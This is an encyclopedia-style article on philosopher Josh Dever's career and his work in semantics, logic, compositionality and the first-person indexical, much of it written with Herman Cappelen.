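# Josh Dever: career and work in the philosophy of language, logic and AI

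## Training, university posts and field of work

Josh Dever is Professor of Philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin. He works mainly in the philosophy of language, the study of what meaning is and how words come to have it. He also works in philosophical logic, which uses formal systems of reasoning to study notions such as truth, necessity and vagueness. He has co-written much of his work, most often with the philosopher Herman Cappelen. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, lists five books by the pair between 2013 and 2021. In the latest, *Making AI Intelligible*, they apply theories of meaning to the question of whether people and AI systems can share concepts and communicate.

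### Education and posts

Dever graduated magna cum laude in philosophy from Princeton University in 1991, then did doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley. He held a US National Science Foundation fellowship from 1991 to 1994 and was recognized as an outstanding teaching assistant in 1996. Stephen Neale, who works on language, and Charles Chihara, who worked on logic and the philosophy of mathematics, directed his dissertation, *Variables* (1998). In it, Dever argued that logicians since Gottlob Frege, the nineteenth-century founder of modern logic, have followed a flawed treatment of words such as "every" and "some". He and Neale had published a paper together in the journal *Mind* in 1997.

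Dever was already teaching at the University at Albany, in New York State, when he received his doctorate. LeMay's profile *Joshua Dever*, from December 1997, described him as in his first semester there and still completing his dissertation. He taught introductory logic and a graduate seminar on the philosophy of language. He also helped to prepare graduate students for the academic job market. The department was sending out its first candidates that year, having reinstated its doctoral programme in 1992. Its chair, Anthony Ungar, told LeMay that Albany had been anxious to hire a specialist in philosophical semantics because its graduate students, and philosophers generally, took a strong interest in the field. Dever told LeMay that a ranking of philosophy departments by Brian Leiter, of the University of Texas at Austin, had just included Albany for the first time. Dever had moved to Texas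 himself within three years.

The exact year of that move is uncertain, but it was between December 1997, when Dever was at Albany, and the summer of 2000. That summer Robert P. George, a legal philosopher at Princeton, replied to Dever in First Things' *A Clash of Orthodoxies* (2000) and referred to Texas as Dever's university.

George was answering an objection to *A Clash of Orthodoxies*, an essay he had published the previous year in First Things, a magazine about religion and public life. The essay attacked what he called the "secularist orthodoxy", a set of views on abortion, assisted suicide, marriage and the place of religion in politics. George tried to show, without appeal to revelation, that Christian moral teaching is rationally superior to these views. He argued that secularists value bodily life only as a means to other things, and so must treat the person as separate from the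 body, which he thought no one could do coherently. Dever's reply began by saying that "an atheist, a liberal, and a philosopher" was as likely as anyone to count as a proponent of the orthodoxy. By George's account, Dever then objected that nearly all the views George described were held only by extreme minorities, and suggested that no such orthodoxy existed. George retorted that a walk across the Princeton campus on a rainy day would turn up dozens of people who held them. In George's summary, this part of the dispute was about how common the views are and did not address his argument about persons and bodies.

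Dever rose from associate to full professor at Texas, though the dates are approximate. An author note on The Portobello Bookshop's *Josh Dever* gives his title as associate professor. The note probably dates from about 2013, since it lists Cappelen's books only up to 2012. By spring 2025 Dever was a full professor, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *College of Liberal Arts Faculty*. He sat on the philosophy department's Graduate Studies Committee, a body of some thirty professors, in both spring 2013 and spring 2025. Two of his colleagues on it, Daniel Bonevac and David Sosa, are also his co-authors.

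Dever has a second connection with Arché, a philosophy research centre at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. Arché made him auditor of its Contextualism and Relativism project and noted his articles on topics such as conditionals, vagueness and compositionality (the principle that the parts of a complex expression and their arrangement determine its meaning). The project is named after two rival accounts of sentences like "This chilli is tasty". Contextualists hold that the sentence expresses different claims in different settings, roughly "tasty to me" when I say it and "tasty to you" when you do. Relativists hold that it expresses the same claim each time, but that whether the claim is true depends on the taste of whoever assesses it.

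In 2014 St Andrews also appointed him to a part-time Professorial Fellowship at Arché. According to Leiter Reports' *Four new part-time “Professorial Fellows” at the Arche Center at St. Andrews* (2014), the other three fellows were Matthew McGrath, L. A. Paul and Gabriel Uzquiano. The posts were officially quarter-time, and Paul and Uzquiano were to spend five weeks a year in residence. Dever's term was to run for five years from 1 April 2014, but he was still using the title after it would have ended in spring 2019. This may reflect a renewal or only an old biographical note, and it is unclear whether he still holds the fellowship.

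### Teaching and supervision

The University of Texas at Austin's *Ph.D. Career Outcomes* lists 42 doctoral graduates for 2020 to 2026. Dever supervised nine of them, four alone and five jointly with a colleague. Several wrote on language. Gabriel Hitel's *Meaning without Assertion*, for example, deals with metaphor and with a speaker's responsibility for remarks that the speaker could later deny having meant. Others wrote on different subjects. Taylor-Grey Miller, co-supervised with Jon Litland, wrote on essence and explanation in metaphysics. Alexander Grossman, co-supervised with Sinan Dogramaci, wrote on evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that a belief is undermined if evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was true. This range fits the interests Dever gives on *Joshua Dever*, a university page for students seeking a research supervisor, which include metaphysics,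 epistemology (the theory of knowledge), ancient philosophy, language and logic.

Some of these students took academic posts, including Miller at Brigham Young University and Henry Schiller at King's College London. Dever supervised Schiller's dissertation with Mark Sainsbury and has also co-written work with Schiller. Grossman became an ontological engineer at the software company Cycorp.

Dever has put much effort into teaching people outside his courses. He set up two email lists, one on logic and one on formal semantics, that send subscribers about 200 words of instruction a day. *Logibeasts* is a short book that teaches propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", by having the reader build Pokémon-style creatures. He has planned to extend it to quantified logic, which adds "every" and "some". He has also drafted a textbook on the formal tools of semantics and has tinkered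 for years with a logic textbook, *Get Rational With These Four Weird Tricks!*, which is meant eventually to cover nearly everything in logic that a philosopher might want.

### The questions of his field

While he was at Albany, Dever told LeMay that he was interested in "the nature of truth and meaning", and in how "language and thought are hooked up with things and events in the world". Philosophers of language now divide that subject into several questions.

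*Semantics* is the theory of what the expressions of a language mean. In the abstract of his 2005 encyclopedia article "Semantic Value", which is on PhilPeople, Dever sets out a common view of how semantics relates to syntax and pragmatics. On this view, syntax generates the structures of sentences, semantics assigns meanings to those structures, and pragmatics describes what the meanings then do in a conversation. Suppose a guest says, "It is cold in here." Syntax identifies "in here" as a unit. Semantics gives the remark's truth conditions, which are how the world has to be for it to be true. In this case, the temperature must be low at the place and time of speaking. The guest may well want the host to shut a window, which is not part of the truth conditions, and pragmatics explains how the host works that out.

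A semanticist works out a sentence's truth conditions by assigning something to each word and stating rules for combining the results. On a simple textbook treatment of "Ann sings", "Ann" contributes a person, "sings" contributes the set of all those who sing, and the sentence is true if the person belongs to the set. This treatment fails for "Nobody sings". The grammar looks the same, but "nobody" doesn't name a person who could belong to the set, and the sentence is true if the set is empty. "She", "that woman" and "every soprano" can also replace "Ann", and each seems to need its own explanation. Dever's early work started from this problem. In 1997 he was looking for a single account of the properties by which all these kinds of noun phrase connect language with the world.

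A semantic theory describes what the words of a language mean, and *metasemantics* is the theory of what gives them those meanings. For example, the English word "gift" applies to presents, while the German word "Gift" applies to poison. A metasemantic theory would explain this difference by something about the speakers, their history or their surroundings. The explanation might lie in what speakers have in mind, how they use the word, or the past events through which the word reached them. Two philosophers can agree on what every word in a language means and still disagree about why the words have those meanings.

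The metasemantic debate has been sharpest over *reference*, the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. Names are the usual test case. On an older view, which goes back to Frege and Bertrand Russell, a speaker attaches a description to a name, and the name refers to whatever fits the description. A good argument for this view starts from the names "Hesperus", for the evening star, and "Phosphorus", for the morning star, both of which turned out to be Venus. If a name contributes only the thing it stands for, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" should be as empty as "Hesperus is Hesperus", and it is hard to see what the astronomers discovered. If each name has its own description, they discovered that the two descriptions fit the same planet.

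Saul Kripke attacked the view in lectures at Princeton in 1970, which he later published as *Naming and Necessity*. One of his examples concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Most people who have heard of Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had done the work, and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. On the older view, people who attach only that description to "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt, since he is the one who fits it. Kripke thought this was plainly wrong, because they would be talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. In place of the description, he offered a picture of how a name is passed on. Someone names a baby, the people present pass the name on to others, and each new speaker means to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from.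 A later speaker refers to Gödel because this chain leads back to him, even if everything the speaker believes about him is mistaken.

Kripke's picture is a form of *externalism*, the view that what our words and thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside our heads. One such fact is the chain behind a name, which a speaker may know almost nothing about. Hilary Putnam made a similar case for ordinary nouns in 1975. He imagined a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person here and a duplicate there might have had all the same beliefs and images when they said "water". Putnam held that they were still talking about different liquids, because each had learned the word from samples of the liquid on their own planet.

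Defenders of descriptions reply that the speaker may attach a more cautious description to the name, such as "the man whom the people I learned the name from call Gödel". This picks out the right man in Kripke's story, but it does so by making Kripke's chain part of what the speaker thinks, and it is doubtful that a child who has just learned a name has any such thought.

A harder problem for the externalist is that names sometimes change what they refer to. Gareth Evans pointed to "Madagascar", which began as a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood and applied it to the island. He meant to use the name as his informants did, and the chain behind our use runs back through him to the mainland, yet "Madagascar" now refers to the island. So the chain cannot be the whole explanation. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers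 associate with it, which is now the island. Kripke thought that speakers' present intention to refer to the island had overridden the older link.

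## Compositionality, variables and logic, 1997–2020

### The slingshot

Definite descriptions, such as "the tallest woman in Texas", seem to stand for a particular thing, but philosophers since Russell have disagreed about whether they refer to things in the way names do. Dever's first paper on the subject, "Slingshots and Boomerangs" (1997, with Stephen Neale), defends the importance of a short proof about descriptions that Kurt Gödel sketched in 1944 and Neale worked out in 1995. The proof concerns sentence connectives, which are expressions such as "it is not the case that" or "necessarily" that make a new sentence out of an old one.

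A connective is *truth-functional* if the truth or falsity of the old sentence settles the truth or falsity of the new one. "It is not the case that" is truth-functional. "Necessarily" isn't, because "Eight is even" and "There are eight planets" are both true, but there might have been seven planets. The proof uses two rules of inference, which look harmless when we apply them to simple sentences on their own:

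- *Conversion* (Neale's ι-CONV) takes us from "Ann sings" to "Ann is the person who is Ann and sings", and back. In symbols, Fa and a = ιx(x = a & Fx) can replace each other, where "ιx" means "the x such that".
- *Swapping* (Neale's ι-SUBS) lets us replace a description with a name or another description that picks out the same thing. If the mayor is the tallest woman in town, "The mayor sings" gives us "The tallest woman in town sings".

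Take any connective C, and suppose that both rules also work on the sentence inside it. Suppose also that Ann sings, Bob dances, and Ann is not Bob.

| Step | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C(Ann sings) | Assumption |
| 2 | C(Ann is the person who is Ann and sings) | Conversion |
| 3 | C(Ann is the person who is Ann and is not Bob) | Swapping: both descriptions pick out Ann |
| 4 | C(Ann is not Bob) | Conversion, backwards |
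| 5 | C(Bob is the person who is Bob and is not Ann) | Conversion, applied to Bob |
| 6 | C(Bob is the person who is Bob and dances) | Swapping: both descriptions pick out Bob |
| 7 | C(Bob dances) | Conversion, backwards |

The proof relied on nothing about "Bob dances" except its truth, so any other true sentence about Bob would have worked. Neale gave similar derivations for false sentences, so a connective that permits both rules has to be truth-functional, at least for simple sentences about named things.

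This is a problem for theories of facts. Let C be "the fact that Ann sings is the fact that …". Step 1 is then obviously true, and step 7 becomes the claim that the fact that Ann sings is the fact that Bob dances. By the same reasoning, all simple facts are one fact. Anyone who believes there is more than one must reject conversion or swapping inside this connective.

Neale thought that the proof indirectly supported Russell's theory of descriptions. On that theory, "The mayor sings" means that there is exactly one mayor and that whoever is mayor sings. "The mayor" is a quantifier phrase, like "every mayor", and doesn't refer to anyone. A follower of Russell can reject swapping descriptions of the same thing inside "necessarily" or "the fact that" and still allow swapping names of the same thing. Neale argued that someone who treats descriptions as referring has more to explain.

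Graham Oppy, in *The Philosophical Insignificance of Godel's Slingshot* (1997), accepted the proof but denied that it had interesting consequences. He argued that believers in facts already have reason to reject conversion. "Ann sings" reports that Ann has a certain property. "Ann is the person who is Ann and sings" reports a general fact if Russell is right, and reports that Ann is identical with Ann if descriptions refer. On either view, that is a different fact from her singing. Oppy compared the slingshot with his own "Cheapshot", the requirement that no theory of facts should make it a fact that the moon is made of green cheese. Every theory has to meet that requirement, but nobody learns anything from it.

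Neale and Dever replied to Oppy in "Slingshots and Boomerangs". They described the slingshot as "a deductive argument meant to draw out inconsistencies already lurking in a position". On this view, it is no objection to the slingshot that the theories it refutes were already inconsistent. They added that the Cheapshot only excludes a particular false claim, while Gödel's proof restricts the logic of facts, since it bears on when one fact is the same as another. They also denied that the proof assumes anything about what names contribute to the meaning of a sentence.

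In *Facing Facts?* (2004), Oppy conceded that he had used "Gödel's slingshot" both for the proof and for the arguments that philosophers build on it, and that his complaint applied only to the arguments. But he maintained that the proof refutes no theory of facts that was otherwise plausible. Neale had offered examples, including a 1948 theory of Arthur Prior's on which logically equivalent sentences stand for the same fact. Oppy replied that such theories fail for simpler reasons. Prior's, for instance, has only particular facts to make "Everything is F" true, but no collection of particular facts rules out a further thing that is not F.

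The remaining disagreement is largely about which theories count as plausible. Oppy grants that some philosophers have been inclined towards theories that the proof rules out, and this seems enough to make the proof useful, even if a careful critic could have found other faults in those theories. Neale and Dever went too far when they wrote that the proof works unaltered in free logic, which allows names that refer to nothing. Mark Sainsbury pointed out to Neale that some free logics must reject conversion, and Neale later acknowledged this. The link with Russell is also open to question. *Rearming the Slingshot?* (2015) sets out a parallel argument without definite descriptions, and if that argument is as good as Neale's, a theory of descriptions can't be the whole answer.

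### Quantifiers and variables

In Russell's theory, "the" is a quantifier, along with "every" and "some". In his dissertation, Dever asks what a quantifier is. In English, "every dog" is a noun phrase that can stand wherever "Fido" can. Logic students learn to rewrite "Every dog barks" as "For every x, if x is a dog, then x barks", in which no single phrase corresponds to "every dog". Here the quantifier "for every x" is an operator on a whole formula. On this treatment, which is Frege's, the sentence attributes something to the property of barking if one is a dog, namely that everything has it.

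In *Variables*, Dever (1998) raised a technical and a philosophical objection to Frege's conception of quantifiers. The technical objection is that logicians have invented many new kinds of quantifier, such as plural ones and branching ones, which are not arranged in a single line, and Frege's conception gives them no adequate way to tell what should count as a quantifier. The philosophical objection is that it separates quantification from reference. A name connects a sentence with a thing in the world and lets us have thoughts about that thing in particular. If "every dog" is really an operator on formulas, it is hard to explain how it connects with dogs, or how the general thoughts it expresses are related to thoughts about Fido.

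Dever's alternative starts with the variable, which he thought logicians had treated with only a few vague metaphors. His model was the pronoun that depends on an earlier phrase, as "she" does in "Ann came in and she sat down". On his account, all noun phrases are fundamentally variables, to which a language adds more or less logical structure. A name, which has the least, is a free variable (one that no quantifier controls) and simply refers, while "every dog" has the most.

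In "Every farmer who owns a donkey feeds it", the pronoun "it" doesn't refer to any one donkey. The phrase "a donkey" can't bind the pronoun in the usual way either, because the phrase is inside the clause "who owns a donkey" and the pronoun is outside it. Dever treated pronouns of this kind as referring to several things at once, here the donkeys that a farmer owns. This gave him a single account of noun phrases.

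### Compositionality and whether it is empty

The dissertation ends with a discussion of compositionality, the principle that the meanings of a sentence's parts and their arrangement fix the meaning of the whole. Semanticists usually defend the principle by pointing out that we understand sentences we have never met before. In the PhilPeople abstract of his 2006 chapter "Compositionality" in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Language*, Dever says a natural hypothesis is that we build such sentences from familiar parts in familiar ways. That hypothesis requires English to have a compositional semantics.

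Pagin and Westerståhl, in *Compositionality I*, make this precise. Write μ(e) for the meaning of an expression e. A semantics is compositional if, for every grammatical rule α, there is an operation r such that

μ(α(u₁, …, uₙ)) = r(μ(u₁), …, μ(uₙ)).

In a small language whose only rule puts a name before a verb, the textbook treatment of "Ann sings" uses an operation r that yields "true" if the person named belongs to the verb's set. If "sweats" and "perspires" stand for the same set, "Ann sweats" and "Ann perspires" must have the same value, because r applies to the same person and the same set in both.

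Another way to state the principle is that replacing a part of an expression with a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole. Pagin and Westerståhl show that the two formulations are equivalent as long as every part of a meaningful expression has a meaning. We can use the substitution version to test whether sets can serve as the meanings of verbs. If we add "Tom believes that …" to the small language, and Tom believes that Ann sweats but has a confused idea about perspiring, then "Tom believes that Ann sweats" is true and "Tom believes that Ann perspires" is false, although the verbs still stand for the same set. Either sets are too crude to be the meanings of verbs in this larger language, or "believes" needs special treatment.

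But the test depends on synonyms. If no two expressions in a language share a meaning, there is nothing to replace, and the test can't fail however strange the semantics is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* illustrates this with an imaginary version of French. "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "le chat aboie" that the cat dances, and "le chat pue" that the skunk eats. No one could work out these meanings from the words, yet a list of the three sentences and their meanings is a function from the parts to the wholes.

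Wlodek Zadrozny proved in 1994 that we can always arrange for this to happen. Let m be any assignment of meanings to strings of words, however irregular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives his result as follows, with s.t for the string s followed by the string t. There is a new assignment μ such that

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

Each new meaning is a function. If we apply the new meaning of "kicked" to the new meaning of "the bucket", we get the new meaning of "kicked the bucket", as compositionality requires. If we then apply that meaning to the phrase "kicked the bucket", we get back the old meaning, which is that someone died. The construction works for any language because each new meaning has its own expression built into it. Two expressions never share a new meaning, even if they were synonyms before, so the substitution test has no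 synonyms to swap.

This does not show that compositionality is empty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone could assign all the new "meanings" correctly and still not know what any of the expressions means. A useful version of the principle therefore has to limit what counts as a meaning.

Heck's *Is Compositionality a Trivial Principle?* makes a related objection to Paul Horwich, who thought it easy to write a compositional theory. On his view, "dogs" means dogs, "bark" means bark, and the two together mean that dogs bark. Heck replies that the theory would give the right meaning whatever structure we gave the sentence, whether we treated "dogs" as a single unit or as "dog" plus a plural ending. It therefore doesn't explain how the sentence gets its meaning from its structure.

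*Compositionality as Methodology* (Dever 1999) takes up Zadrozny's result and treats compositionality as a constraint on how we should construct semantic theories. Dever had already taken this approach in his dissertation, where he sets out a challenge to compositionality, disputes that challenge, proves a stronger formal result and still gives reasons for working compositionally. In a later review of a book by Zoltán Szabó, he calls the principle "a general constraint on the shape of a theory of meaning". This seems right. Zadrozny's result guarantees that some compositional theory exists, but nothing guarantees a theory of the kind semanticists want, one whose word meanings a speaker could learn and then use to understand new sentences.

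Bryan Pickel and Brian Rabern have since used the 1999 paper in an argument about quantifiers. Suppose x is Fido. "x barks" and "x exists" are both true, but "For every x, x barks" is false while "For every x, x exists" is true. So a formula's truth value can't determine the truth value of its quantified version. The usual solution, from the logician Alfred Tarski, assigns to each formula all the ways of giving values to its variables that make it true. This restores compositionality, but the meanings it combines are no longer just truth and reference.

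Pickel and Rabern argue in *Against Fregean Quantification* (2023) that Frege's approach, which had seemed to avoid this, also requires giving up either compositionality or the central place of truth and reference. They conclude that a fully compositional version of Frege's semantics is only Tarski's in another notation, with names as variables. Dever had also treated names as variables in 1998, but he came to the idea by looking for what noun phrases have in common.

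### Possible worlds as a story

Compositionality is a stronger constraint when a philosopher proposes a particular meaning for some class of sentences. Dever's "Modal Fictionalism and Compositionality" (2003) examines one such proposal, for sentences about what is possible or necessary. David Lewis held that "There could be blue swans" is true because there are blue swans in some other universe, as real as ours. Many philosophers find Lewis's account of possibility useful but can't believe in the other universes. Gideon Rosen suggested in 1990 that they could treat the account as a story. "There could be blue swans" would then mean "According to the story of many worlds, there is a world with blue swans". Someone can accept that without believing the story, just as we can accept that, according to Conan Doyle, a detective lived in Baker Street.

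Dever objected that putting "according to the story" in front of what we assert doesn't work for conditionals whose "if" clause contains a claim about possibility. For example, "If a perpetual motion machine is possible, this textbook is wrong" becomes "According to the story, if some world contains a perpetual motion machine, this textbook is wrong." If we then learned that such a machine is possible, the original sentence would let us conclude that the textbook really is wrong, but the new one would let us conclude only that it is wrong according to the story.

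We could put the prefix on the "if" clause alone, as in "If, according to the story, some world contains a perpetual motion machine, this textbook is wrong." Now the conclusion is about the real textbook. But this is a different proposal. Rosen's rule was about what someone *asserts* with a sentence about possibility, and a person who says "if a perpetual motion machine is possible" hasn't asserted that it is. The fictionalist now has to give the clause a meaning that it can keep in any larger sentence. The condition is also odd, since we would not normally expect a physics textbook to be wrong because of what happens in a story. Dever worked out a compositional version of fictionalism and then criticized that as well.

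### Pointing at two people

"Reviving the Parameter Revolution in Semantics" (2018), which Dever wrote with Pickel and Rabern, raises the problem again with pronouns. If someone points at a basketball player and then at a jockey while saying, "He is tall and he is not tall," the remark is true. Yet it looks like a contradiction, since "he" presumably has the same meaning each time.

Richard Montague and David Kaplan had found a way for a word with one meaning to contribute different things to different sentences. They evaluated each sentence relative to a context, which includes the speaker, the place and the time, among other things. "I" always means the speaker, so it contributes Ann when Ann speaks and Bob when Bob does. This approach is the revolution of the title. But if "he" means the man the speaker is pointing at, and both parts of the sentence have the same context, then both occurrences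 of "he" contribute the same man, and the sentence is false whichever man that is.

Semanticists can avoid this by supposing that there are two words, "he₁" and "he₂", that sound alike. They would then need a third for someone who points three times, and so on without end, although English speakers seem to learn the word only once. This solution would also give up the appeal of Montague and Kaplan's idea, which was that a single word could function differently in different places. The three authors wanted to revive that idea.

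One way to give "he" a single meaning would be to let the context change during the sentence. Suppose the context supplies a list of the people the speaker points at. "He" could always mean the person at the top of the list, and each use would remove that person. "Is tall" would then apply to the basketball player and "is not tall" to the jockey. But the order of the words would now affect what they contribute, so the rule for "and" couldn't simply evaluate both halves in the same context.

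### Vagueness, dispositions and decisions

Dever wrote about vagueness with Nicholas Asher and Chris Pappas in "Supervaluations Debugged" (2009). Supervaluationists call a sentence "supertrue" if it is true on every reasonable way of making its vague words precise, so "He is tall or he is not tall" is supertrue even if he is borderline tall. Critics objected that some rules of classical logic fail if supertruth is the only kind of truth. Asher, Dever and Pappas answered that we can keep the rules if we also recognize truth relative to a particular way of making the words precise.

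In "The Conditional Fallacy" (2006), Dever, Daniel Bonevac and David Sosa examined attempts to define dispositions by conditionals, such as Gilbert Ryle's claim that to call sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve if submerged. A standard objection is that testing for a disposition can change whether the object has it. For example, a dead wire might be connected to a device that makes it live as soon as anything touches it, so it would give a shock if touched even though it is not live now. In a 2011 sequel, "The Counterexample Fallacy", they argued that critics conclude too much from such cases, since a counterexample to one definition doesn't show that every definition of the same form fails.

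"This Paper Might Change Your Mind" (2020), written with Henry Schiller, is about how words can affect a decision without giving new information. A traveller who already knows that trains are sometimes late may switch to the bus when a friend says, "The train might be late", because the remark draws attention to a possibility the traveller had been ignoring. Dever and Schiller model this as a change in how the traveller values a range of possible outcomes, with no change in the traveller's information.

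## Work with Herman Cappelen on language and the first person, 2001–2021

Herman Cappelen, Dever's most frequent co-author, is a Norwegian philosopher who finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 1996, two years before Dever. Neale and Chihara supervised them both. Cappelen wrote his dissertation on quotation and the nature of words, and later held posts at Vassar College, Oslo and St Andrews. He is now Chair Professor of Philosophy at the University of Hong Kong.

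Their first joint paper, "Believing in Words" (2001), starts from a puzzle about reports of belief. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, because she doesn't know that her colleague Clark is Superman. Normally we can swap the two names without affecting whether a sentence is true: if Superman is in the lift, so is Clark Kent. After "Lois believes that", the swap can make a true sentence false. Philosophers call such contexts *opaque*.

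Like Frege's puzzle about Hesperus and Phosphorus, this puzzle is hardest for anyone who thinks a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, philosophers since Frege have understood the semantics of belief reports mainly through puzzles of this kind. Opacity became central to Cappelen and Dever's first book together, where they used it to argue against a widely held view about the word "I".

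### The case for the first person

*Indexicals* are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. In 1979 John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail kept getting thicker. At last Perry realized the torn sack was in his own trolley, and he stopped to deal with it.

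Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his behaviour changed only when he came to think "I am making a mess". Learning that John Perry was making a mess would not explain the change, since a man who has forgotten his own name could learn that and go on looking for John Perry. A description would not explain it either, since he might not realize that he fits it. Perry concluded that nothing can replace "I" in explaining what he did, and he called the word an essential indexical.

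In the same year, David Lewis added a stranger case, in which two gods know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thought both gods could know all this without either knowing which of the two he is. So there is something left to know even after one knows every true proposition. Lewis described this further knowledge as ascribing a property to oneself, and called such attitudes *de se*, Latin for "of oneself".

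In *Understanding 'I'* (2017), Cappelen and Dever call the resulting view "a form of orthodoxy". They complain that everyone remembers the examples but hardly anyone can state the argument that is supposed to follow from them.

### The claims the book separates

Cappelen and Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), don't deny that people use "I" or that the shopper learned something. They deny that the first person is philosophically deep, and they separate several claims that others had run together:

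- *Action*: nobody can act without "I"-thoughts.
- *Content*: "I"-thoughts have a special kind of content, such as Lewis's self-ascribed properties.
- *Error*: some judgements, such as "I have toothache", can't be mistaken about who it is that has the toothache.
- *Perception*: what we see and hear represents the world in an irreducibly first-person way.
- *Grammar*: sentences like "John expects to win" can only report a first-person thought.

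Cappelen and Dever answer Lewis by arguing that his case of the two gods is another of Frege's puzzles. Lewis took a proposition to be a set of possible worlds. Superman is Clark Kent, so the worlds where Superman can fly are the worlds where Clark Kent can fly, and on Lewis's theory the thought that Superman can fly has the same content as the thought that Clark Kent can fly. A thinker can therefore know every proposition in Lewis's sense and still be ignorant in the way Lois is. This is a good reply to Lewis's theory of propositions, but the cases are not quite alike. Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, and we can state that fact without an indexical. The gods could accept every true sentence that contains no indexical and apparently still wonder which god they were.

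Cappelen and Dever imagine someone whose pain centres are wired to another person's teeth. Her pain is evidence of the other person's toothache, so if she judges that she has a toothache, she is wrong about whose it is. Someone who holds that people can't make this kind of mistake about themselves can fall back on "I am in pain", which the wiring doesn't make false.

The claim about grammar depends on how people hear certain sentences. In one example, John is too drunk to recognize himself on television, points at the screen and predicts that "that guy" will be the next mayor. Cappelen and Dever think an onlooker could correctly say that John is so drunk he actually expects to win. The reviewer of their book *The Inessential Indexical* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews heard the same sentence as false.

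### Explaining action without "I"

The claim about action matters most, and Perry's argument for it seems to rest on a substitution test. If we replace "I" with another expression for Perry, the explanation fails. Cappelen and Dever point out that explanations of action are opaque in general. Suppose Lois jumps off a roof because she believes that Superman is below. "Because she believes that Clark Kent is below" doesn't explain her jump, yet nobody infers that thoughts about Superman are essential to action. But as the Notre Dame reviewer says, Perry treated the failed substitution only as a symptom. His real claim was that "I"-thoughts are what get us to act.

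Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that any explanation of an action that leaves out the agent's "I"-thoughts lacks an indexical component and is therefore necessarily incomplete. A single possible action with a complete explanation that leaves out "I"-thoughts would refute this claim. They call such explanations *impersonal action rationalizations*, and one of their examples explains why a man called François ducks to avoid a bullet.

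| | With "I"-thoughts | Impersonal |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | François is about to be shot. I am François. So I am about to be shot. If I duck under the table, I will not be shot. | François is about to be shot. If François ducks under the table, he will not be shot. |
| Desire | That I not be shot | That François not be shot |
| Action | I duck under the table | François ducks under the table |

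An obvious objection is that François's friend across the room could have every belief and desire in the right-hand column and still not duck under the table. Cappelen and Dever answer with the "action inventory", the range of actions an agent can perform. When an intention matches something in the inventory, the agent acts. Otherwise the intention produces no action. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in his friend's. François needn't think of himself as the one who can do it, any more than he needs to think about which muscles to use.

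In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, a draft reply to critics, Cappelen and Dever (2017) say they offered the inventory only to prove that action could work this way. They add other models, including Robbie the Robot, who uses cameras and a GPS receiver to build a map of his surroundings. The map includes Robbie himself as one more object, labeled "R". His program puts a book on a table by finding the book nearest to R, closing the distance between them, and moving the book with R's arms. Cappelen and Dever then give him goals, in the form of maps of how the world should be, and ask what he still lacks that real action requires.

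Critics may answer that "R" is special because the program measures distances from R and moves R's arms, even though "R" is a label like any other on the map. Cappelen and Dever reply that if a "first-person belief" is just whatever belief produces action, the essentiality claim is true by definition and uninteresting. They also describe a robot with fixed arms that acts whenever an object reaches a certain place, and so doesn't need to track itself. This example seems enough to refute a claim about every possible action.

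Cappelen and Dever call the mistake behind the opposing view the "Overrepresentation Fallacy". To catch a fly ball, a fielder has to run so that the rate of change of the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation stays constant, but he doesn't need any belief about tangents. Similarly, a person pressing buttons on a fax machine has to be in the right place relative to the buttons, but it doesn't follow that she has to represent where she is.

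Robbie's label resembles an idea from an early ally, Ruth Millikan, who published "The Myth of the Essential Indexical" in 1990. Morgan explains in *Temporal indexicals are essential* (2018) that, for Millikan, each person has an inner name for herself that is wired to her body, so that a desire containing the name makes her move. The person voices these thoughts with "I", but the inner name isn't an indexical, because her using it isn't what makes it refer to her. Millikan's view supports Cappelen and Dever's case against essential indexicals. It gives less support to their larger claim that the first person is unimportant, since it still gives each person a special way of thinking about herself.

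### Mistaken identity

In 2017, José Luis Bermúdez tried to supply the argument that Perry and Lewis had left unstated. His argument has three premises. First, a set of beliefs and desires can't be the whole of an agent's reasoning if someone could have them all and not act. Second, an agent with all the impersonal beliefs and desires won't act if she believes she isn't the person they are about. Third, she could always believe that. For example, if François has lost his memory and thinks he is someone else, he may want François to survive and yet stay where he is. Bermúdez concludes that the impersonal explanation must have left something out.

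Cappelen and Dever answer with another example from the book. Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He wants her not to be hurt, so he closes the door. None of these attitudes is about Herman, so he can correctly believe that he isn't the person they are about and still close the door. Bermúdez could insist that Herman must also want *himself* to close the door. Morgan, who defends essential indexicals on other grounds, sees no reason to accept this. We make a fist without first forming a desire to twitch our arm muscles, and perhaps Herman can close a door in the same way.

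They also think that the first premise sets too high a standard for explanations. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes there is some in the glass. She could have had the same desire and belief but been tied to a chair, or also believed that lifting the glass would cause everyone on earth to be tortured. In either case, she wouldn't have picked it up. Yet nobody concludes that the ordinary explanation needs an extra belief about torture. Cappelen and Dever say that explanations of action hold under normal conditions, and that we may design some of them for people who know who they are.

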